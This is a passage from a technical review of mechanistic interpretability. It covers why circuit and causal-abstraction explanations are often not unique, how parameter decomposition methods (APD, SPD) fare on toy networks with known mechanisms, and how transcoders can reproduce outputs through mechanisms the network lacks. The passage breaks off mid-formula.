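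Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first of their two searches started from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every assignment of logic gates to neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

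The second search started from algorithms. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested two of them, looking for groups of neurons that could implement each intermediate gate. They tested each placement of gates onto neurons with interchange interventions. While the network processed one input, they replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with the same neurons' activity on a second input, then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, which included placements of both algorithms.

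When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts partly exaggerate the problem. The circuit search tests a circuit by removing everything outside it at once, a weak test that a lookup table can pass. It can also count the same circuit twice, once with a useless neuron added. But the algorithm search uses more demanding interventions and still finds thousands of solutions. The counts also miss some solutions, because the circuit search never assigns one gate to several neurons and, in the larger experiments, skips circuits that keep most of the network.

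Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network can have many explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. The evidence is mixed on whether language models, which have much more to compute, have fewer still. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the differences might not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common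 when it was high.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show how such ties arise. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Three explanations reproduce the network's normal output exactly: only A matters, only B matters, or both do. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between the first two, and no rule that treats A and B alike can break it.

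Interventions can break it, as this table shows.

| | Normal output | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 | X = 1, A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B matters | X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both matter | X | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation agrees with the network throughout. Adding interventions can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, so adding tests never makes things worse. It is harder to know which tests to add. For example, the ablation test in SPD and VPD would not settle this case. If A is marked as important and B is not, the decomposition passes because the output stays the same whether B is kept, weakened or removed. It would also pass with the roles reversed. In a large network, nobody knows in advance where the redundant pathways are or which interventions would separate them.

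### Unlimited translation

The algorithm search depends on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues allowed only fairly simple translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without that limit.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of a complicated system. A reversible alignment map converts the activations at each layer into an equal number of new variables, and each variable in the algorithm is assigned its own group of these. An intervention applies the map, changes a group, and converts everything back into activations. The algorithm is a valid abstraction if such interventions always have the effect it predicts. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations or similar linear functions, but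 the definition does not require this.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
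- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two shapes match. Every input produces a distinct activation vector, so the map can label each vector "match" or "no match" according to the input that produced it, even if the network never compares the shapes. When an intervention then produces a new combination of labels, the map can convert that combination into an activation vector that leads to the algorithm's output. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists.

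In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm. The network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and be able to produce every output. Networks that work in completely different ways meet these conditions, so an explanation that fits all of them gives no information about any particular one. The lookup table of made-up components has the same defect.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads about two people who are together, one of whom gives something away, and must name the other as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models. In a model with 410 million parameters, which only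 began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's older philosophical argument that if any mapping from physical to computational states is acceptable, a system can be said to implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map gives someone control over the network, and they are willing to call that implementation. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child uses a general method to judge whether shapes or faces are the same, we should expect that method to work on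 arrows too.

There is some evidence that this test works. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But accuracy was high in the main experiments, where the test examples were new but the names were not, so the result depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the contrived maps are very hard to learn in practice. In the experiments, this was true for one algorithm, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but the maps for the other algorithms could be learned.

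Restricting the maps to linear ones helps only partly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable the researcher hoped to find. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A linear map will also miss any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose between these risks.

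Statisticians met a similar problem much earlier, in nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture of them. If you stretch each of two independent sources so that its values follow a bell curve, rotate the pair by some angle, and undo the stretching, you get two new sources. These are also independent and have the same distributions as the originals, but each is a mixture of both. With a suitably altered mixing function they generate exactly the same data, so nobody can tell from the data alone which pair is real. Aapo Hyvärinen's work made this difficulty well known, and Locatello and colleagues (2019) drew the same conclusion about disentanglement, the attempt to make a network learn separate factors without labels. Narrowing the choice requires something more, such as extra information about the sources or limits on the mixing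 function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to sparse autoencoders, which also try to infer hidden causes from activations alone. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice, but it helps only to the extent that real features are sparse.

### Preferring the shortest description

The parameter methods narrow the choice by preferring short descriptions, following the minimum description length principle. This works well in extreme cases. Four numbers describe 5I more briefly than a hundred million components do. A nonlinear alignment map would also lose its advantage if its length counted as part of the explanation, since the map may be more complicated than the algorithm it supports.

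Preferring the simplest explanation works less well when the candidates are similar in size. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node, and they report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. In the example with A and B, the two smallest explanations are the same length, and both are wrong about some interventions.

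Researchers must also decide what a decomposition should describe. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders optimize for short descriptions of a network's activations, while VPD optimizes for short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. They want a short description of the computation, including what the nonlinearities do, and admit that the length of the weights' description is only a proxy for this. A rank-one matrix takes two vectors to write down whether it feeds one neuron or a thousand, but the computation could be far harder to understand when it feeds a thousand.

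The loss also doesn't penalize the size of the auxiliary network that predicts causal importance in VPD. This network has eight transformer layers, and its published dimensions imply about 400 million parameters in those layers alone, while the language model it helps to decompose has 67 million. The ablation test reduces this problem, because it stops the auxiliary network from supplying answers through its choice of which parts to switch on. But to measure the full description length, one would have to decide whether the rule for selecting parts belongs to the explanation.

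### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to give up on uniqueness. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise accept several explanations if each is good enough for prediction and control. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the related possibility that a single VPD decomposition could offer both shorter, rougher descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

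*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines this view with a stricter reporting standard. Researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, but some explanations will then answer those questions better than others. If several do equally well, a method should report all of them instead of an arbitrary one. Repeating a decomposition with different random seeds can reveal some of the alternatives, but agreement between seeds might only mean that the optimiser is biased towards one solution.

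This position seems sensible, but it allows fewer explanations than it might appear to. The explanations "only A matters" and "only B matters" predict the network's normal output equally well. But if someone who believed the first deleted A to remove the behaviour, the network would still produce the same output through B.

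## Toy networks with known mechanisms: the record of parameter decomposition

The most direct way to check a decomposition method is to try it on a network whose mechanisms researchers already know. Braun and colleagues tested APD this way on several very small networks, and Bushnaq and colleagues then ran SPD on most of the same networks and some harder ones. Both groups report that their method recovered the known mechanisms with a small error.

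The value of these results depends on how researchers knew the ground truth. Braun and colleagues wrote the weights of only one network by hand. The other networks were trained, so researchers inferred their "known" mechanisms from the task and the weights. The two papers' inferences differ for one matrix.

### Features in superposition

The simplest test uses the network from "Toy Models of Superposition", which squeezes features through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct them:

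x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each entry of x is one feature, present on 5 per cent of inputs with a strength between 0 and 1. One version passes 5 features through 2 dimensions, and a larger one passes 40 features through 10.

Braun and colleagues take each mechanism to be a rank-one matrix holding one column of W. If only the third feature is present, we can replace W with its third column and the output hardly changes, because the ReLU already filtered out the slight interference at the other outputs. This argument is good but not a proof, and Braun and colleagues call the columns only "reasonable candidates". Standard matrix factorisations could not find these mechanisms even in principle. Singular value decomposition, for example, gives at most 2 parts for the small network and 10 for the large one.

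Two scores measure how well a method recovers the columns of W. Both match each column of W with the same column in one of the components, choosing the component where that column points in the most similar direction. The mean max cosine similarity is the average cosine of the angle between each original column and its match, so a score of 1 means that every direction matches exactly. The mean L2 ratio is the average ratio of the match's length to the original column's length. A score below 1 means that the components are too small.

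| Network | Method | Mean max cosine similarity | Mean L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

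APD found the right directions, but its components were up to a tenth too small. Braun and colleagues suspect that the rank penalty caused this. In practice it penalises the size of a component's singular values, so shrinking a component lowers the loss. The components still have to sum to W, so others make up the difference, and each ends up containing a little of the others' mechanisms. SPD penalises how often a subcomponent is important, not how large it is, so shrinking a subcomponent doesn't reduce the penalty.

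Both scores have a serious flaw, because they measure only whether the right column appears in some component, regardless of what else that component contains. A single component equal to W would get a perfect 1 on both, since each of its columns is identical to the corresponding column of W. SPD's rank-one limit excludes this particular solution, and the plots in both papers show components with one large column and little else. From the scores alone, we could not tell whether APD had divided the network at all.

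APD was also very brittle on the smaller network. Braun and colleagues got their result only by estimating each component's effect using the decomposition instead of the original network, an adjustment that did not help elsewhere. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds.

### A hidden identity matrix

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad part with several narrower ones. For example, a transcoder could describe a layer that just copies its input with one latent for dogs, then one for each breed, then one for each breed in each kind of weather. Each refinement could lower the transcoder's loss, even though the layer copies every input in the same way.

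Braun and colleagues argued that parameter methods avoid feature splitting, because extra parts would stop the components from summing to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix I into the superposition network:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged. A method that splits features would cut the matrix into five parts, one for each feature that passes through it. The correct decomposition is a single part of rank two, which SPD has to express as two subcomponents that are important together.

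The importance penalty favours the wrong answer here, because with features this sparse, five separate parts would add less to the penalty than the undivided pair. The same limit that applied to the matrix 5I prevents the split. Five directions in a plane are not linearly independent, so five single-feature parts could not sum to the matrix.

In the smaller network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents for each matrix. It kept five for W and two for I, and the others shrank to almost nothing. In the larger network, it kept 40 for W and 10 for I. APD failed to find the mechanisms in either network.

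This ground truth is more certain than most because Bushnaq and colleagues inserted the identity matrix themselves. The two subcomponents have no individual meaning, since infinitely many pairs of rank-one matrices sum to I. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model, where it would be one of the few mechanisms known in advance.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

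The superposition network stores features but does very little with them. For a harder test, Braun and colleagues designed the compressed-computation network, which takes 100 features, each present on 1 per cent of inputs with a value between −1 and 1. For each feature, it has to output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

A fixed random matrix maps the features into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose maps the stream back to the outputs. The residual stream carries xᵢ to the output, so the network's single MLP layer only has to compute the 100 ReLUs, which it does with 50 neurons.

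The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which is to give each neuron one function and ignore the other 50. It treated all the features about equally, used several neurons for each function, and gave outputs that were somewhat too small (about 1.6 where the right answer was 2). The researchers therefore expected to find 100 mechanisms in the MLP's input matrix, each connected to many neurons.

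To check this, they measured each neuron's contribution to function i by multiplying how strongly it reads feature i by how strongly it writes to output i. If a component is the mechanism for that function, each neuron's contribution in the component should match its contribution in the whole network.

APD found a component for each function, though the contributions were again too small and some components also partly computed a second function. Braun and colleagues revealed this overlap by removing half of the components at random while keeping the ones responsible for the features present. The output usually changed little, but the errors formed two clusters. In the cluster with larger errors, a removed component had apparently been helping to compute the function of a feature that was present. SPD matched the contributions closely for all 100 functions and did not have this problem.

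The number of parts SPD found in this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave it exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix and it could not have found more.

Another, more basic reason for caution about the input matrix is that it could be split into one piece per feature even if its weights were random. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so we can always write the matrix as an exact sum of 100 rank-one pieces, each of which responds to only one feature. When that feature is absent, the piece outputs zero, so removing the piece changes nothing. Finding the 100 pieces shows that SPD's optimisation works, which is an improvement on APD, but it is not good evidence that the pieces are mechanisms the network learned.

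### One output matrix, two answers

The MLP's output matrix maps the activity of the 50 neurons to a vector in the residual stream. The ground truth for this matrix was less obvious. The network might use a separate mechanism to write out the result of each function, or it might use the whole matrix as one mechanism that carries all the neurons' activity back to the residual stream, much as the identity matrix passes everything through unchanged.

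In January 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that APD had divided the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function, and counted this as a success. In June, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that SPD had divided the matrix into 50 subcomponents, but that a single active feature made many of them important at once. They interpreted the 50 as one component of rank 50, concluded that APD's answer had been wrong, and attributed the error to a poor choice of k, the number of components that APD keeps active. They acknowledged that they had originally been unsure which answer to expect.

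They give three reasons for preferring SPD's answer, which are suggestive but not decisive. SPD's components did not take on secondary functions, its neuron contributions were closer to the original network's than APD's were, and its results seemed to fit a theory that they had not yet published. However, the contributions were calculated differently for the two methods. APD's figures combine one component's share of the input matrix with its share of the output matrix, so shrinkage in either lowers the result. SPD's figures combine one subcomponent of the input matrix with the whole output matrix, so they can't show whether the output matrix should be divided.

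A stronger argument is that the limit that applied to the identity matrix also applies here. A hundred patterns of activity over 50 neurons cannot be linearly independent, so no exact split by function exists. An approximate split might still be possible, but with a lot of interference. The input matrix avoids this limit because it reads from a space with ten times as many dimensions as there are features. So SPD's answer is probably right.

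SPD does not give that answer at every setting. If the weight on the importance penalty is too high, SPD splits the *output* matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature, which is close to the answer that Bushnaq and colleagues rejected. Low importances and a high output error are some warning of this, but someone who expected 100 parts might well have taken the result for a success with some remaining noise.

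That is more or less what had happened with APD. Its 100 parts came close to summing to the weights, gave nearly the right outputs and matched what the researchers thought the network was doing. Symptoms such as the shrinkage and the secondary functions looked like ordinary imperfections. The decomposition was plausible, and it was accepted as correct because nobody had an independent account of the output matrix to compare it with. Its correctness came into question only through a second method.

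### Finding the right settings

Toy networks can also make a method look better than it is if researchers adjust its settings until the expected answer appears. Braun and colleagues acknowledge how much tuning APD needed. Limiting components to rank one in each layer nearly solved the problems caused by a poor choice of k, and SPD later included a similar limit.

APD had the most trouble with the network whose ground truth was the most certain. Braun and colleagues wrote this network's weights by hand so that it approximated four trigonometric functions, each switched on by its own control input and computed by its own ten neurons. Small changes in settings led to very different results. The decomposition they show was, in their words, "cherry-picked" from many runs, and even that one has some weights in the wrong component or where the original network has none. They suggest that APD may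 do worse on hand-written weights than on trained ones. If so, hand-written networks are less useful as tests.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD's importance weight needs much less precise tuning than k, but they still varied it across networks, from 0.003 for the smallest superposition network to 0.000005 for the deepest network. Some of this variation may reflect differences in the size of the networks' output errors. For networks without a known ground truth, they recommend checking that the output error is negligible and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. They also recommend choosing settings that recover any mechanisms already known. This is sensible, but a mechanism used to choose the settings can no longer serve as a test of the result.

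### Computation spread over several layers

Mechanisms in real networks may span several layers, so Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons between two MLP layers and trained the network on the same task. Each function now used neurons in both layers, so its mechanism should include weights from both. APD again found roughly one component per function, but more components than before handled two functions, and the method struggled with deeper networks.

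SPD succeeded on a two-layer network and on a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 features. These results are better evidence about the number of parts, because SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one, and reduced the input matrices to one subcomponent per feature. It treated all the layers' output matrices together as a single component.

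However, the results depended on the random seed, and in the two-layer network the contributions were consistently a little too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. Each SPD subcomponent also belongs to a single matrix, so subcomponents have to be grouped to form a mechanism that spans several layers. SPD did not do this grouping. Bushnaq and colleagues did it by hand, which was easy because they knew what the groups should be, and they note that other networks would need a clustering algorithm.

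### What the compressed-computation network computes

Braun and colleagues chose the cautious name "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network might not be computing in superposition, which means using interference-tolerant codes to compute more functions than a network has neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found good evidence that it was not. Bushnaq and colleagues cited a 2025 early version of this work in a footnote.

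The problem lies in the random matrix that spreads the features over the residual stream. Its directions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly, so reading the features back mixes a little of each into the others. The MLP can lower the loss by correcting for this. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the MLP's task is therefore equivalent to learning

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. Nobody had intended the term Mx to be part of the task.

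A network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.083 per feature when M is zero. In the original setting, the trained network had a lower loss than this, but when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs did not. Making M larger increased the advantage up to a point. When they took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, its loss immediately rose to that of the simple 50-function solution. This is evidence against the possibility that M only helps training find a good solution, which the network could then use without M.

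The network's mechanism is not fully understood. Its neurons read and write mostly along the about 50 directions in which M is strongest, and a network constructed from M alone reproduced part of the advantage.

This doesn't make SPD's decomposition wrong. The input matrix still splits neatly by feature, as almost any matrix in that position would. But the researchers had called the mechanisms known while misunderstanding how the network achieved its low loss. They probably misunderstood the multi-layer networks too, since those use the same random matrix and task.

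The results that still hold come from easier cases. In the superposition network, every weight in W belongs to one column and therefore to one mechanism, and in the hand-written network, every neuron serves one function. Decomposing networks like these only requires sorting the weights into groups. The difficult question for parameter methods is whether mechanisms are still additive when they share neurons, and the compressed-computation network was supposed to help answer it.

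A modified version may yet do so. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing term, and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so computing every function roughly gives a lower loss than computing half of them perfectly and the rest not at all. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with squared error it learned 50 and did not learn the other 50.

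Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out most of the solution. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve combinations. The output matrix recovers the feature from the combination. When they moved the activity produced by one feature to the neurons of another whose combination was the same size, the strongest output was the second feature every time. A network built from the list of combinations and only three other numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one. The simple 50-function solution had a loss about 28 times as high.

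They plan to use this network to test APD, SPD and other methods. It would be a better test than the original, because researchers worked out this network's mechanism before any decomposition method had produced a candidate. Splitting the input matrix by feature will be easy again, so the results on the output matrix will be more informative.

### An induction head

None of these networks has attention layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The network reads a sequence of random tokens in which a special marker appears twice, once somewhere in the middle and once at the end. It must predict the token that followed the first marker.

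A transformer of this kind has to solve the task in two steps. In the first layer, the token after the marker receives the information that it follows a marker. In the second, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. This two-step mechanism is called an induction head. In each layer, a query matrix and a key matrix determine where each position attends, and a value matrix determines what it copies.

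SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix and kept one in each, except in the second layer's value matrix, where it kept 11. Most of them were important at the positions the two-step account predicts. Christensen and Smith also tested the account directly by withholding positional information from the token after the marker in the first layer. That token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to about 0.09.

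The decomposed network's outputs were almost identical to the original's. Its attention patterns were also very close in the second layer, with a divergence of 0.002, but in the first layer the divergence was 0.385. Much of the first-layer divergence may come from positions that do not affect the final prediction, which is all the training loss measured. Even so, comparing outputs alone would not have revealed the difference.

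The ground truth here is an algorithm, not a set of weight matrices, so it doesn't determine how many subcomponents there should be. Christensen and Smith suggest that the value matrix needs more than one because it has to distinguish 128 tokens. That is reasonable, but we can't determine from the task whether 11 is the right number. They acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

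They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two subcomponents specific to an athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport and had little effect on other facts.

With so few examples, SPD often produced degenerate solutions. It wrote new computations into parts of the network that the two sentences did not use, typically by making a few subcomponents in the last layer produce the right word directly. It could then mark almost everything else as unimportant. Random ablations did little to prevent this, presumably because they can test very little with only two sentences. Christensen and Smith reduced the problem by replacing only a random selection of layers at each training step, so that the new computations had to work alongside the original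 weights.

A decomposition can also make the opposite error and leave out mechanisms that the network has. This is a risk when several mechanisms do the same job, because the importance penalty favours keeping only as many as the output requires. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on a toy network designed to contain redundant mechanisms. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and their equivalents appeared in the remainder, the part of the weights that the method treats as unimportant.

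## Toy networks where a transcoder gets the right output by the wrong route

Unlike a set of parameter components, a transcoder does not have to add up to the network's weights. In two toy experiments, researchers found transcoders that used mechanisms the original networks did not have. The researchers had specified both networks exactly, so they knew the true mechanisms without having to infer them from trained weights.

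### A latent for one repeated input

Olah published the simpler experiment in August 2025, as a preliminary note. The network takes a vector x and outputs the absolute value of every entry, using two neurons for each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each entry of x is zero on some inputs and a random number between −1 and 1 on the rest. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Its sparsity penalty used tanh, which levels off as a latent's activity grows, so the penalty was closer to a count of active latents than a plain sum of their activity would be. Transcoders trained with a plain sum tended to learn duplicate latents.

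Olah then added copies of the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) to make up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a new latent that responds to p and outputs p. Olah calls this latent a datapoint feature. The network has no equivalent. When it receives p, three ordinary neurons fire, one for each non-zero entry. The transcoder's latents for those three entries had also rotated so that they no longer responded to p.

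As a made-up example of this trade-off, suppose the datapoint latent computes ReLU(10(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 29) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. The latent for x₁ changes from ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the latents for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way. On p, these three latents output 0 and the datapoint latent outputs 1, so the transcoder gives the right output with one active latent instead of three. It is also right on (1, 0, 0). But on (1, 1, 0), the network outputs (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0). This error hardly raises the training loss if the entries are rarely active together.

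Olah varied the share of repeated data and the weight on sparsity, and found that their product determined whether datapoint latents formed. In the example, each repeat of p saves two active latents, so if repeats make up 5 per cent of inputs, the average saving is 0.1 latents per input. Memorising p lowers the loss by that saving times the sparsity weight, which suggests why the product matters. Doubling either the share or the weight doubles the reduction in loss, and if either is zero there is no reason to memorise p.

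To measure memorisation, Olah takes a latent's output o on the input p and computes

ReLU(o·p̂ − max(o₁, o₂, o₃))

where p̂ is p scaled to length 1. He then adds up the results for all the latents. A latent that outputs (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. One that outputs (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. He describes the score as crude, and it works only if you already know which input to check.

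That is a problem for language models, which probably do memorise some of their training text. A faithful transcoder should have latents for that text, so we could not tell from a datapoint latent whether the model or the transcoder had memorised it. The transcoder's training data can affect the answer even when the model stays the same. Barez and colleagues list as an open question how sensitive cross-layer transcoder circuits are to the choice of training data.

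### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed repair uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the first three rows and columns of the network's Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the made-up transcoder, the same nine entries are all 10, so each output seems to depend on all three inputs, even though its value is correct.

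We compare Jacobians instead of weights because two layers can have the same mechanism but different weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering the neurons changes the weight matrices but leaves this sum unchanged. So does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

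Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Computing both matrices in full would take a lot of compute, so training instead multiplies each by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint latent, but the latents for the three entries in p stayed slightly rotated.

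A transcoder can also satisfy this penalty by the wrong route, using latents with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian while barely being active. For example, a latent could compute ReLU(100x₁ − 99.99) and multiply the result by 0.01 before adding it to the output. When x₁ is 1, its activity is only 0.01 and it adds 0.0001 to the output, but it adds 1 to the Jacobian. This latent barely increases a penalty on total activity, whereas it adds as much to L0 as any other active latent. Olah found that the tanh penalty helped significantly because it is closer to L0. He also suggests penalising each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which depends on the product of its input and output weights. In this example the product is 100 × 0.01 = 1, the same as for an ordinary latent.

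A perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. The small components are side effects of superposition, and copying them would make a transcoder harder to understand without making it more useful. There is therefore no obvious threshold for a good enough match.

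The same uncertainty affects Jacobian comparisons on real language models. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) found that in an 18-layer model the match between transcoder and MLP appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. But a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, so sparsity itself causes part of the mismatch.

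More worryingly, nearly all of the 0.3 match came from latents that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The other latents reached about 0.05 on their own, and most of them did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder with a different random seed. These latents may improve the reconstruction without corresponding to anything the layer does. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that they tested only small changes to the input, and some of these latents represent clear concepts that no single neuron represents.

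*Sparse Transformer* gives more encouraging evidence about transcoders. It describes a small language model in which every MLP output is a sum of eight known neuron vectors, chosen from 8,192. A transcoder with the same width and sparsity recovered those vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, against 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. The paper attributes the difference to the transcoder's harder task, arguing that having to reproduce the layer's behaviour rules out convenient but unfaithful solutions. The absolute-value experiment is a counterexample to the strong form of that argument. The transcoder in *Sparse Transformer* may also have learned a wrong mechanism, since its normalised reconstruction error was just 0.01 even though its vectors were, on average, well short of matching the known ones.

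### A two-step circuit replaced by a lookup table

A transcoder for a single layer can diverge from the network only within that layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge more, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to every later layer.

Ameisen and colleagues introduced this freedom because language models often seem to amplify a feature over several layers, and listing it again at each layer is tedious. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT reduced them all to latents in layer 1. But the per-layer transcoders also had Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two concepts reinforced each other, and the CLT's account left this interaction out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if the concepts really interact like this in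 the model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

With a language model, it is hard to find out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) therefore uses a small network with hand-set weights, which computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

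If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If the values are the other way round, f is 1. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

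The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents in each layer on all 16 possible inputs. When the sparsity pressure was strong enough, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents per input, all in the first layer.

Only eight of the first-layer latents were alive, and together they formed a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. The CLT therefore gets the final answer directly from the inputs, whereas the real network gets it from e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the real network's two layers destroys the answer.

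Ordinary per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they found both steps. Their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the whole expression was true. The two methods had the same reconstruction error, so a researcher could not tell from the error alone which one had found the network's mechanism.

Ablation tests rule out the similar lookup table that threatens parameter methods, but a CLT's loss includes no comparable test.

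### Why skipping a step lowers the loss

A CLT pays for active latents, and once a latent is active, it can write to further layers at almost no extra cost. If the method simply keeps a fixed number of latents active, the extra writing is completely free. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used does charge for it, but very little. For a latent with activity a, the penalty is proportional to

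tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

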